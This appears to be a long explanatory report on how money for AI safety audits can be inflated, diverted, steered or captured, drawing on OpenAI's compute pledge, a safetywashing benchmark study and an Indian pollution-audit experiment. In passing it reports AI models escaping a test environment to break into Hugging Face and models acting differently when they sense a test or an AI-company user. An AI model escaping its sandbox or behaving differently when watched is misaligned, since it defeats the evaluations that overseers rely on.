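# Protecting money set aside for AI safety audits and evaluations from misuse and capture

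## The money set aside for AI audits and the ways it can be lost

AI safety audits and evaluations examine AI models and the companies that develop them. Developers do some of this work themselves, but since 2026 they have been under pressure to let outsiders do it. Governments, charitable donors and investors also pay for outside examinations. This funding has quickly grown several times over, and there are few agreed rules for handling it, which exposes it to the same padded bills, misuse and favouritism that occur in construction and foreign aid.

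### What evaluators do, and who they are

An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or how it behaves. Testers typically give the model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. Some tests measure ability, for instance at hacking or biology, and others look for bad conduct, such as lying or doing things nobody asked for.

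An audit is a check of a developer's claims, practices or compliance against a stated standard. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to verify what a company claims about safety and security and to evaluate its systems and practices, using information that the public can't see. The paper grades audits on four "AI Assurance Levels". At Level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At Level 4, they could rule out serious deception by the company, though nobody yet knows how to do an audit at Level 3 or 4. Costs rise with the level, so two contracts for an "audit" may cover very different amounts of work.

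A spending audit differs from a safety audit because it checks how the money was used. A developer can pass a safety audit even if nobody has ever examined the bill for it.

Most outside evaluators are small. CNBC (2026) lists nonprofits such as METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, alongside big consulting and accounting firms such as Accenture. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models know about biology. Vals AI and LMArena are for-profit startups. The British and American governments each have a testing institute. A few evaluators, called embedded evaluators, now work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR researchers company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

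### Where the money comes from

Developers are the most obvious payers, but the amount they pay is the hardest to estimate. Anthropic has said that it pays Accenture directly for an embedded team. Brundage and colleagues note that developers and evaluators usually work under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers also give in-kind support (computing time, model access or staff). METR takes no funding from AI companies but uses "significant free tokens", which give it free use of their models.

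Public budgets are modest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal testing body, had $10 million for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, and the same amount in each of the two previous years, according to a secondary source, Granted AI's *NIST's Quiet AI Safety Empire*. Some public money is given out as grants. In March 2025 the UK government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund under its AI Security Institute for outside researchers working on problems such as AI misuse. This money is in addition to the institute's running costs.

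Donors have given much more. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that a philanthropic initiative raised about $38 million in October 2024 for a joint project of METR and the research organisation RAND, including about $17 million for METR. On 14 August 2026 METR announced commitments of around $71 million over the preceding six months. In 2024 it received $13.6 million in contributions and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax filing in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. The $71 million is more than eight times what METR spent in 2024 and seven times the annual budget of the US government's testing body, though the comparison is loose because a commitment may cover several years and the money hasn't yet been received.

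A smaller case is AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage launched in January 2026 to develop auditing standards. It had by then raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it was seeking, according to *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (Kahn, 2026). The full $13 million would cover 14 staff for two years, or about $464,000 per staff member per year, all costs included. AVERI's donors include an AI insurance company and current and former employees of AI developers. These ties are conflicts of interest because they could reasonably be expected to bias someone's judgement, but they aren't evidence that anyone's judgement was biased.

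Commercial money also comes from customers who buy tests and investors who expect more of them to do so. In August, Krishnan (2026) announced in *Series A* a $40 million investment round for Vals AI at a $400 million valuation, and said that revenue had already reached eight times the 2025 total. Developers pay Vals to test their models; Krishnan, its co-founder, compares them to students paying to sit a university entrance exam, according to Inc. Russia. LMArena (2026) raised $150 million in January and reported over $30 million a year in paid evaluation work. It works with companies including OpenAI, Google and xAI. Its main product measures how useful people find a model in everyday tasks, so not all of this is safety money.

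### Why demand jumped in autumn 2026

The immediate cause was a run of accidents. OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late August, METR staff helped write the report on what went wrong. CNBC notes that METR took no payment for this work. Anthropic and Meta also disclosed incidents of their own. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development and for outside evaluators inside AI companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman soon endorsed embedding evaluators.

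The White House followed on 29 September with its Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the Trump administration's new name for AI. Leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out the four layers of control that companies training and deploying the most advanced models should have:

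- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and deployment;
- an internal team that checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds;
- an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the controls;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from everyone above.

The accord was a change of course for an administration that had been suspicious of many safety evaluators because of their ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement whose supporters often favour slowing AI down. But Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that the document has no legal weight, though President Trump called it "morally binding". The law firm Crowell & Moring's summary, *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive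 Orders* (2026), also treats it as a voluntary alternative to regulation.

The accord also came without dates. On 3 December the six companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting on compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors to finish. Any company that hadn't yet chosen an auditor had four weeks to find one, in a field where most organisations are tiny. It is also still undecided who should pay in the long run. Anthropic has said that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and that it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources.

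### Four kinds of loss

Most of the money set aside for AI audits is earmarked, meaning that someone has promised it for a stated purpose or legally restricted it to one. It can be lost in four main ways. The examples here are invented.

**Inflation** means paying or reporting more than the work is worth. For example, an evaluator might run an automated test in an afternoon and bill for three weeks of expert time.

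**Diversion** means using earmarked funds for something else. For example, a nonprofit receives a grant to test models for dangerous knowledge of biology and spends part of it on a fundraising campaign.

**Steering** means arranging for a favoured contractor to get the work. For example, a manager at an AI developer might write the requirements for an audit so that only a former colleague's firm can meet them.

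**Capture** is a condition, more than a single act, in which those being checked, or their allies, control who is paid, for what, or what is reported. For example, an evaluator that gets nearly all its income from three developers may learn not to propose tests they would dislike. This can happen without any money going missing. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the pressure to CNBC as an auditor wondering, after an unfavourable report, "Is my business going to dry up?"

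Not all of these losses are illegal. Knowingly billing for days that nobody worked is fraud. Paying double because nobody asked for a second quote is waste, but usually not a crime. A private company that gives its audit work to a director's old friend has usually broken no law, as long as there was no bribe or deception. A public agency that did the same would probably have broken procurement rules. Since so much of this money is private, lawful favouritism may well be a bigger problem than theft, and prosecutors can do nothing about it.

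### Following $10 million from promise to check

Suppose a developer promises $10 million for outside evaluations but doesn't disclose that $3 million of this is credit for using its own models, valued at list price. The credit costs the developer $1 million to supply, so the promise is inflated by $2 million before anyone has done any work, quite possibly without breaking any law. A developer could also divert money at this stage by counting the salaries of staff it already employed toward the promise.

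The other $7 million is cash, which the developer sends through a funding channel, in this case a nonprofit intermediary. The intermediary keeps $500,000 as an agreed fee, which is reasonable, but spends another $500,000 on a policy conference unrelated to testing models. The conference spending is diversion, and whether it is also unlawful depends on the grant agreement.

With $6 million remaining, the intermediary's programme director steers the evaluation contract to a firm that charges $3,000 a day, although an equally good rival would have charged $2,400. The contract provides for 2,000 days of work. It also lets the developer veto any finding before publication and choose which models the firm may test. Those clauses cost nothing, but they allow the developer to capture the evaluation.

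At the payment stage, the firm bills for all 2,000 days, though it worked only 1,600. This is inflation again, this time of $1.2 million, and it is fraud if the firm did it knowingly. In the final check, an accountant confirms that a report arrived and that the invoices match the contract. Nobody looks at timesheets or repeats any of the tests. If the programme director also picked the accountant, the check has been captured too.

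Of the original $10 million, $4.8 million paid for days of work that took place and $1 million for computing. The work would have cost $3.84 million at the rival's rate, so a further $960,000 was lost to steering. Only the false billing is clearly a crime, and it is probably the easiest loss to prevent, since anyone with access to the timesheets could find it. The veto over findings doesn't show up in the accounts, but it could make the entire budget worthless.

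### Why this money is hard to protect

Few people can do the work. METR had fewer than 50 full-time staff in October 2026. Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* reports that its chief executive, Beth Barnes, has said it is short of talent rather than money, and that it has advertised salaries of up to $503,000. At that top rate, $71 million would pay for about 140 years of one person's work. Kahn notes that developers compete for the same people, often with lucrative offers. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that an audit team must mirror the development team role for role, which makes the shortage worse. When only two or three evaluators can do a job, competitive bidding doesn't achieve much. It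 is also hard to tell whether the buyer steered the contract to a favored evaluator or made a sensible choice, because the two will often know each other anyway.

Much of the work is secret, often for good reasons. AVERI tested Google's Gemini model using an arrangement that hid the questions from Google and the model's inner workings from AVERI. Google then received a confidential report, and nobody published a safety score, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). This kind of arrangement protects the test from gaming, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the work was good or worth the price. In Anthropic's system of outside evaluation, the lowest tier of evaluators needs the company's permission to publish, UA.News reports. Spending can also be hard to track, even where the law requires disclosure. American nonprofits file public tax returns,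 but in October 2026 METR's most recent one still covered 2024. At that pace, the public may not see how METR spent its 2026 money until 2028.

There is also no standard price to compare a bill against. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* reports that when Stanford researchers released a benchmark called HELM in 2022, the computing fees for running it on a single model ranged from $85 to $10,926, depending on the model. Human judgement would be an additional cost. The figures are old, and an expert could explain most of the gap by the models' sizes and list prices, but a finance officer looking at one invoice probably couldn't.

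The hardest problem to solve is that the buyer can't easily judge an audit's quality. A reassuring report may mean that the model is safe, or that the test was weak. NPR describes a case in which SecureBio agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate a model before release, but got four. Under a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. We know about this case only because SecureBio disclosed it. Some models also behave differently when they recognise a test. In August, researchers at Transluce found that models' answers varied with who the user seemed to be, and tended to be more cautious when the user seemed to work for an AI company. The effects were small on average, but newer models' written reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person, which makes the change harder to catch. An honest evaluator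 may therefore struggle to prove that its work is sound, and a lazy one's poor work is harder to detect. Buyers in most markets want good quality, but a developer paying for its own audit may prefer a gentle one.

### The record on proven misuse

The press coverage, company statements and tax records cited above contain no proven case of theft or fraud involving AI evaluation money. In the closest case, which METR reported on 31 August 2026, outside attackers breached the evaluator's security and stole a key that gave access to publicly available AI models. METR believes that they reached no sensitive information, and the incident did not involve anyone misusing a budget they were in charge of.

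Blaze Media's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), a partisan attack on METR, warns that the group's connections create opportunities for "fraud, and corruption". Its evidence is a list of personal ties. For example, METR grew out of an organisation led by a former housemate of Amodei's, and METR's chief executive had links to effective altruism as a student. Such ties can fairly raise questions about conflicts of interest, but the article identifies no missing money, false invoice or bribe.

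There may still have been cases, because the evidence above does not come from a systematic search of court files, charity regulators' decisions or government inspectors' reports. The field is also young, and if an evaluator sent a false invoice in October 2026, a court would probably not have dealt with it by December.

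## Defining what counts as safety spending

A developer can greatly shrink a safety budget without committing fraud. No general legal definition of "safety spending" exists, so a company that promises it mostly decides for itself what to count, and courts would never take up most of the doubtful choices.

### How a budget shrinks without theft

The easiest way to misuse safety money is to relabel other work as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably reduces accidents and also makes the model sell better, so a developer can book the work as safety or as product development. Some spending is hard to classify even in good faith. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and testing takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. The monitoring exists for safety, but it is also part of the cost of running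 risky experiments, and none of that spending funds outside tests.

Existing staff and overhead are harder to object to because they are real costs, but counting salaries that a company was already paying raises the announced total without adding any safety work. An evaluation programme does need some overhead, meaning shared costs such as rent, lawyers and management, but there is no obvious limit to the share of the company's rent that a developer can charge to it.

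Model credits can make up most of a headline figure even if they cost little to supply. For Project Glasswing, which lets companies and other organisations use a powerful model to find security flaws in software, Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in direct donations. Anthropic was right to state the two sums separately, because a single figure of $104 million would not have shown that less than 4% was cash or that the $100 million in credits was a maximum.

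A company or its foundation can also announce money that it only expects to spend. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion without giving a time frame, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In March 2026 it pledged $1 billion over the next year. At that rate, spending the $25 billion would take 25 years. The nonprofit gave out $7.6 million in 2024. Much of the new money is for health research and for softening AI's effects on jobs and mental health, so even if the foundation paid the full amount, the total wouldn't show how much went to safety testing. The $1 billion figures announced by Anthropic and Accenture call for similar caution.

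### OpenAI's promise of 20%

The best-known dispute over a safety budget concerns computing power, or "compute". In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a new team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years" to the problem.

That phrase has several possible meanings. The South China Morning Post took it to mean a fifth of OpenAI's computing power. But "secured to date" suggests a share of what the company had in July 2023, which would be a shrinking part of the total as the company grew. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of capacity in the first year and doubled it annually, to 200, 400 and then 800. A fifth of each year's capacity would add up to 300 units over the four years. Setting aside 20 of the original units for all four years would come to 80.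 Spreading those 20 units over the period, at five a year, would come to only 20, a fifteenth of the highest figure.

The announcement also left it unclear who would get the compute. OpenAI called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many teams to contribute. It did describe the new team's work as additional to existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT.

OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people in May 2024. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited six anonymous sources who said the team had never received anything close to the promised 20%. It got a much smaller share of the regular quarterly budget, and managers routinely refused its requests for more. One source said nobody had explained how to calculate the 20%, which might have meant 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. Jan Leike, who had co-led the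 team, wrote after resigning that it had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI didn't respond to Kahn's request for comment. Holmes reports in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea* that OpenAI said it had folded the researchers into its broader research arm.

That summer, five US senators asked OpenAI what steps it was taking to dedicate 20% of its computing resources to safety research or, failing that, what the real percentage was. Their letter is on the website of the Office of Senator Brian Schatz. OpenAI replied that it would keep its promise of 20% for safety-related research "over multiple years", according to BNN Bloomberg (2024), but did not say how much it had delivered. Chief executive Sam Altman then described the promise as a commitment to "safety efforts across the entire company", in a post reproduced by NDTV. That is much wider than the 2023 announcement,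 since it includes the everyday work on ChatGPT that the announcement had treated as separate. A company might meet the wider promise just by counting work it already does.

A more precise estimate came out in April 2026. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI #16*, quotes a New Yorker investigation in which four people who worked on or closely with the team put its resources at 1% to 2% of the company's compute. One researcher said most of this was on the oldest machines with the worst chips. Researchers believed OpenAI kept better hardware for profitable work, which OpenAI disputes. When Leike complained to Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, she reportedly told him the commitment had never been realistic.

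The two investigations support each other, though some of the same people may have spoken to both, and the published accounts rest on interviews rather than computing records. The percentages are also shares of different totals. If OpenAI's capacity had doubled by 2024, 2% of the new total would be 4% of what it had in July 2023. That is still far below 20%, but the promise ran for four years, so the company could say until July 2027 that the rest was still to come.

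Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems, but he gave no figure in the remark, which thezvi quoted. OpenAI's estimate for monitoring is about 20%, the same percentage as in its 2023 promise, but it is a percentage of a different quantity, so it doesn't show that the company kept that promise.

### Can a statistical test identify safety work?

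In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tried to use measurement to separate safety research from ordinary AI progress. They define "safetywashing" as passing off gains in general capability as gains in safety, and they asked which popular safety benchmarks make this possible.

The researchers first took the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of general ability, including mathematics, medicine and common sense. Using principal component analysis, they found the weighted combination of scores on which the models differed most. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's "capabilities score". They then ranked the models by capabilities score and again by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means that more capable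 models tend to do worse on safety. They treated anything below 40% as low. For comparison, the capability tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average.

| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | The model understands long texts (used in research on supervising advanced AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
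| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
| Human Jailbreaks | It resists prompts designed to get around its safeguards | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It doesn't just repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | It lacks knowledge that could help with biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied correlated closely with general capability. A developer could raise those scores by training a bigger model and report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues also warn that researchers applying for grants have a reason to describe capability work as safety work, though the study didn't measure how often this happens.

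A funder couldn't use these correlations to decide what to fund. They describe benchmarks, but funders pay for people and projects, and some of the most useful projects, such as an audit of a developer's security, have no benchmark. A low correlation also doesn't show that a benchmark is good, as Ren and colleagues acknowledge. A test that gave random scores would have one too. Evaluators run dangerous-capability tests to find out how much a model can do, so the results can be expected to correlate strongly with general capability. A funder that paid only for uncorrelated work would exclude these tests.

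The figures are also from 2024. Ren and colleagues suspect that some tests of robustness measured something distinct in earlier models but no longer do, so a funder would need to repeat the calculation with current ones. Applicants could also learn to pick benchmarks that pass. The method seems most useful when a developer charges a research project to the safety budget because it improved a safety score. The funder can then ask whether the score rose by more than the model's general improvement would predict.

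### What the law enforces

If a donor gives an American nonprofit money and restricts it in writing to testing AI models, charity law requires the nonprofit to use it for that. The nonprofit also has to report it in its accounts as money with donor restrictions. If it spends the money on something else, the state attorney general can usually take it to court. Money that the nonprofit's own board sets aside for testing doesn't have this protection, because the board can change its mind.

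American accounting rules also prevent a nonprofit from booking a conditional grant as income before it has met the conditions, such as completing a set number of tests. The nonprofit must record gifts in kind at fair value, roughly what they would sell for in an ordinary sale, and explain how it reached the figure. If large customers normally get a discount, the list price is probably higher than fair value. The public tax return is less helpful because it leaves out donated services and the free use of equipment, so the free model use that METR gets from developers may not appear there.

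These rules do much less about a company that promises to spend money on its own safety work. OpenAI's business is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider interests beyond its shareholders' and publish an annual benefit report. But Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* explains that the corporation's board decides what to report. The OpenAI Foundation files public tax forms, but Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told WTOP News that such forms were not well suited to showing how far OpenAI's activities serve its charitable mission. Companies also don't have to list safety research separately in their ordinary accounts.

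Outsiders depend heavily on what companies choose to tell them. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that an institute graded nine companies on safety using mostly public information, supplemented by a survey that four of them didn't answer.

A company can still get into legal trouble for misleading the public. In November 2026 the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accused OpenAI of violating state law, including its unfair competition law. It alleges that the company misled people about its monitoring and the security of its test environments. The allegations are unproven, and the complaint's introduction concerns safeguards rather than the computing promise. But a specific false statement about a safety budget could plausibly attract a similar claim. Vague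 statements would be harder to challenge, which unfortunately gives companies a reason to avoid specifics.

### Writing a promise that someone can check

The first step is a written definition with exclusions. An evaluation budget might cover "payments to outside bodies for testing models or auditing safety practices" and exclude product improvements, routine security, lobbying and conferences. The exclusions probably matter more than the description of what the budget covers, because a developer can make almost anything fit a broad purpose.

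The developer should then choose a baseline year, publish what it spent on the same items that year, and count only the increase. A fast-growing company can exceed a fixed baseline without giving safety higher priority, so the developer should also report this spending as a share of its total research budget. If it promises compute, it would need to state the quantity, the type of chip and a schedule.

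The money also needs a separate account, so that a spending auditor can trace each payment. Better still, the developer can give it to an independent nonprofit as a legally restricted gift, which the developer can't quietly take back in a bad quarter. The drawback is that testing methods change quickly, while altering a restriction may require the donor's consent or a court's approval. The gift agreement should therefore name the purpose without prescribing particular tests.

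Finally, the developer should report cash and in-kind support separately, giving the amounts promised, contracted and paid for each. A contract can provide less than was promised, even when the promise isn't about money. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access for embedded evaluators. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, describes the agreements OpenAI signed with four evaluators on 16 November. One of them, Apollo Research, will send a team of six for four months, with access to selected models and records. thezvi welcomes the agreements but judges that they fall short of Altman's pledge. OpenAI presents them as fulfilling its commitments under the White House accord, which may also be true.

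### Recalculating a $100 million pledge

Suppose a developer announces that it put $100 million into "independent AI safety evaluation" this year. The total consists of $40 million in model credits at list price, $25 million in salaries for existing staff, $15 million in overhead and $20 million paid to evaluators. Under a strict definition, only new spending on outside evaluation counts, and credits go in a separate column at what they cost the developer to supply.

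Assume that evaluators use $24 million of the credits, at list price, before the rest expire, and that supplying them costs the developer a third of that. Assume too that $3 million of the overhead is for things that exist only because of the programme, such as a secure testing room, and that the developer paid outside evaluators nothing the year before.

| Item | Announced | New cash spending | In-kind support, at cost |
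|---|---|---|---|
| Model credits | $40 million | $0 | $8 million |
| Existing staff | $25 million | $0 | $0 |
| Overhead | $15 million | $3 million | $0 |
| Payments to evaluators | $20 million | $20 million | $0 |
| **Total** | **$100 million** | **$23 million** | **$8 million** |

Of the $100 million announced, the programme has cost the developer $31 million, including $20 million paid to evaluators in cash. The other $69 million consists of $25 million for staff the developer already had, $12 million for ordinary overhead, $16 million in unused credits and $16 million in markup on the credits that were used.

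People could disagree in good faith about how to count the credits. An evaluator that would otherwise have paid full price has saved $24 million, and its accountant might defend that as the fair value. An evaluator with a small budget would have bought much less, so the credits are worth less to it. Calling the credits a gift is also odd if they are for testing the developer's own models, since no one can test a model without using it. The developer could avoid most of the disagreement by publishing the amount of use, the list price and its own cost.

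The baseline could change the result even more. If the developer had paid evaluators $15 million the year before, only $5 million of this year's payments would be new, or a twentieth of the sum it announced.

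## Choosing who pays the evaluator

A developer can spend all the money it promised for evaluations and still not get an honest one. Under most current contracts, the developer picks the evaluators, negotiates their fee and decides whether to rehire them. Pollution auditors and credit-rating agencies have long worked on similar terms, and researchers have measured how inaccurate their reports are.

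### How an honest evaluator can become lenient

Suppose an evaluator earns $2 million a year from one developer, and a harsh report would raise the chance of losing that contract from 10% to 40%. Publishing the report would cost the evaluator $600,000 a year in expected income. This matters even if the developer never threatens anyone, because the evaluator's managers can calculate the loss themselves.

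Evaluators can also protect their contract without writing anything false. They might spend most of their time on risks where the model does well, accept a shorter testing period, or put a serious problem under "recommendations". Some of this may not be deliberate. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research suggesting that auditors find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests.

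Evaluations can become more lenient even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five equally honest evaluators estimate the chance that a model could help with a serious cyberattack at 6%, 8%, 10%, 12% and 14%. A developer that always hires the evaluator with the most lenient record will publish 6%, although the average estimate is 10%. After a few years of such choices, the lenient evaluator has grown and the strict ones have lost staff. Price competition has a similar effect, because a developer that mainly wants a certificate has little reason to pay for careful testing.

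Payment by the developer is a conflict of interest, not fraud. To measure how much bias it causes, someone has to repeat the evaluators' work and compare the results, as Duflo and colleagues did in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, a heavily industrial Indian state, ordered plants with high pollution potential to have a yearly environmental audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollution and sent a report to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

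A plant could buy an audit report for as little as 10,000 rupees, then about $200, although proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the readings they reported. The board thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. This happened under rules that looked strict. The board recertified auditors every two years, an audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and auditors who filed inaccurate reports could lose their certificates.

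Duflo and colleagues worked with the board to test an alternative in 2009 and 2010. Their sample was all 473 small and medium-sized plants that had to have this kind of audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. They randomly chose 233 plants for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
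- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool. This covered the average cost of the work plus a small margin, and was nearly twice the 24,000 rupees that plants under the old system reported paying on average.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced back-checks, repeating a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

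Late in the second year, the colleges also checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. For airborne particles, auditors had reported 93% of these plants as within the legal limit, and had placed 73% of the plants between 75% and 100% of the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that range and 59% over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings were false passes.

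Under the new system, false passes fell by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some false reporting continued, though. For airborne particles, auditors reported 39% of plants just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

Some audit firms worked under the old and new systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's readings under the two systems, the readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants under the new one. These firms had been able to report high pollution all along, so better auditors signing up for the new system can't explain the difference.

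Plants responded to the stricter reports by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Nearly all of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also raise the estimate, which falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the researchers cap the most extreme readings.

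The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed, because most of the cuts came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to fear from the board. The board warned of closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution more than ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where a plant was only slightly over. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300.

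Duflo and colleagues tested the four measures as a package because the sample was too small to try each one separately, so the experiment can't show how much payment from a pool achieves by itself. They argue that the parts depend on one another. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and keep inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still win them work. A randomly assigned auditor whose fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring will skimp on measurement too.

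Reported pollution at plants under the new system had been falling, then jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants when accuracy pay began. This is separate evidence on accuracy pay, but it is weaker than the main result because something else could have changed at the same time.

### Whether the reform lasted

The board adopted a version of the new system in 2015. J-PAL, the research network to which Duflo and colleagues belong, reports in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* that software has assigned auditors at random across the state since March of that year. Plants now pay a fixed fee, whereas in the experiment the pool's money did not come from the plants. The evaluation funder 3ie adds that academic auditors were to recheck the work, but it doesn't list paying auditors for accuracy as part of the 2015 scheme. It attributes the adoption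 partly to unusual local conditions, including court supervision and broad agreement, even among industry and auditors, that the old system had failed.

Random assignment of auditors has remained in use in India. Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020) reproduces a notice that the board would still assign auditors randomly for 2020–21. Vision IAS's *Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change notifies Environment Audit Rules, 2025* (2025) explains that the central government later included random assignment in national rules.

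The quality of the audits is more doubtful. In 2022 India's national auditor, the CAG, found that in every case it examined, Gujarat's environmental auditors had measured noise only in the daytime, and the state pollution board had not challenged them. Water Today's *CAG dissatisfied with Gujarat pollution panel's functioning* reports that the audits also lacked data on total emissions, that the public couldn't see the audits, and that the state had abolished 223 posts at the board. These are failures of coverage and follow-up. The CAG didn't repeat the comparison between auditors' readings and back-checks, so its findings can't show whether auditors went back to inventing readings.

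An AI version of the scheme would face further difficulties. Competent evaluators may disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas two laboratories can measure the same chimney ten days apart and compare their numbers against a legal limit. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms to draw from, but a lottery among two or three AI evaluators would add little. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business, as an AI evaluator would. Finally, the plants cleaned up because the board could shut them down, and the White House accord gives nobody that power over an AI developer.

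The comparison of audit firms that worked under both systems probably applies best to AI evaluation, because it concerns how auditors respond to incentives and depends little on the fact that they were auditing pollution. A developer that cites an evaluator's good reputation is relying on the evaluator's character, but in Gujarat the same audit firm's reports changed with the terms on which it worked.

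### Credit ratings paid for by issuers

Credit ratings resemble AI evaluations more closely in some ways, because a few agencies make difficult judgements about events that haven't happened yet. A company or bank that sells bonds or other debt normally pays an agency to rate how safe the debt is. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks bundled loans and paid agencies to certify the bundles as AAA, the safest grade. AI policy researcher Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's employee objected, the bank could take its business to a more compliant competitor.

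Duflo and colleagues summarise two studies from 2011 that tried to measure the bias. Griffin and Tang compared two teams within a single agency, one that rated bundles of debt for clients and one that monitored the ratings afterwards. The monitoring team, which was further from the business side, made more accurate judgements, and the gap between the two teams' judgements predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake.

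Neither study was an experiment. The agencies in the second comparison could have used different methods, for example, though that wouldn't easily explain why the gap grew with the money involved. The studies also concern ratings that later defaults can prove wrong. An evaluator who puts the risk of a catastrophe too low may never face such a test, or may face it only once.

In 2008 New York's attorney general reached an agreement with the rating agencies that required issuers to pay for ratings up front. Payment in advance makes it harder for a client to withhold the fee over a result it dislikes. AI evaluators could easily ask for the same term, though it wouldn't stop the client from hiring a different evaluator next time.

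### Comparing the payers

AI evaluations can be funded in at least five ways. Each can work well but leaves developers or their allies a way to gain control.

| Model | Best case | Route to capture |
|---|---|---|
| Developer payment | Work starts quickly, and the developer cooperates with people it chose | The developer drops evaluators whose reports it dislikes |
| Donor funding | An evaluator can publish an unwelcome report without losing income | Donors favour certain topics or groups; developers withhold access |
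| Pooled fund | No single developer can cut off an evaluator | Developers act together through the fund's board, or threaten to leave |
| Government levy | Developers must keep paying after a bad report | Developers lobby the officials who set the levy and choose evaluators |
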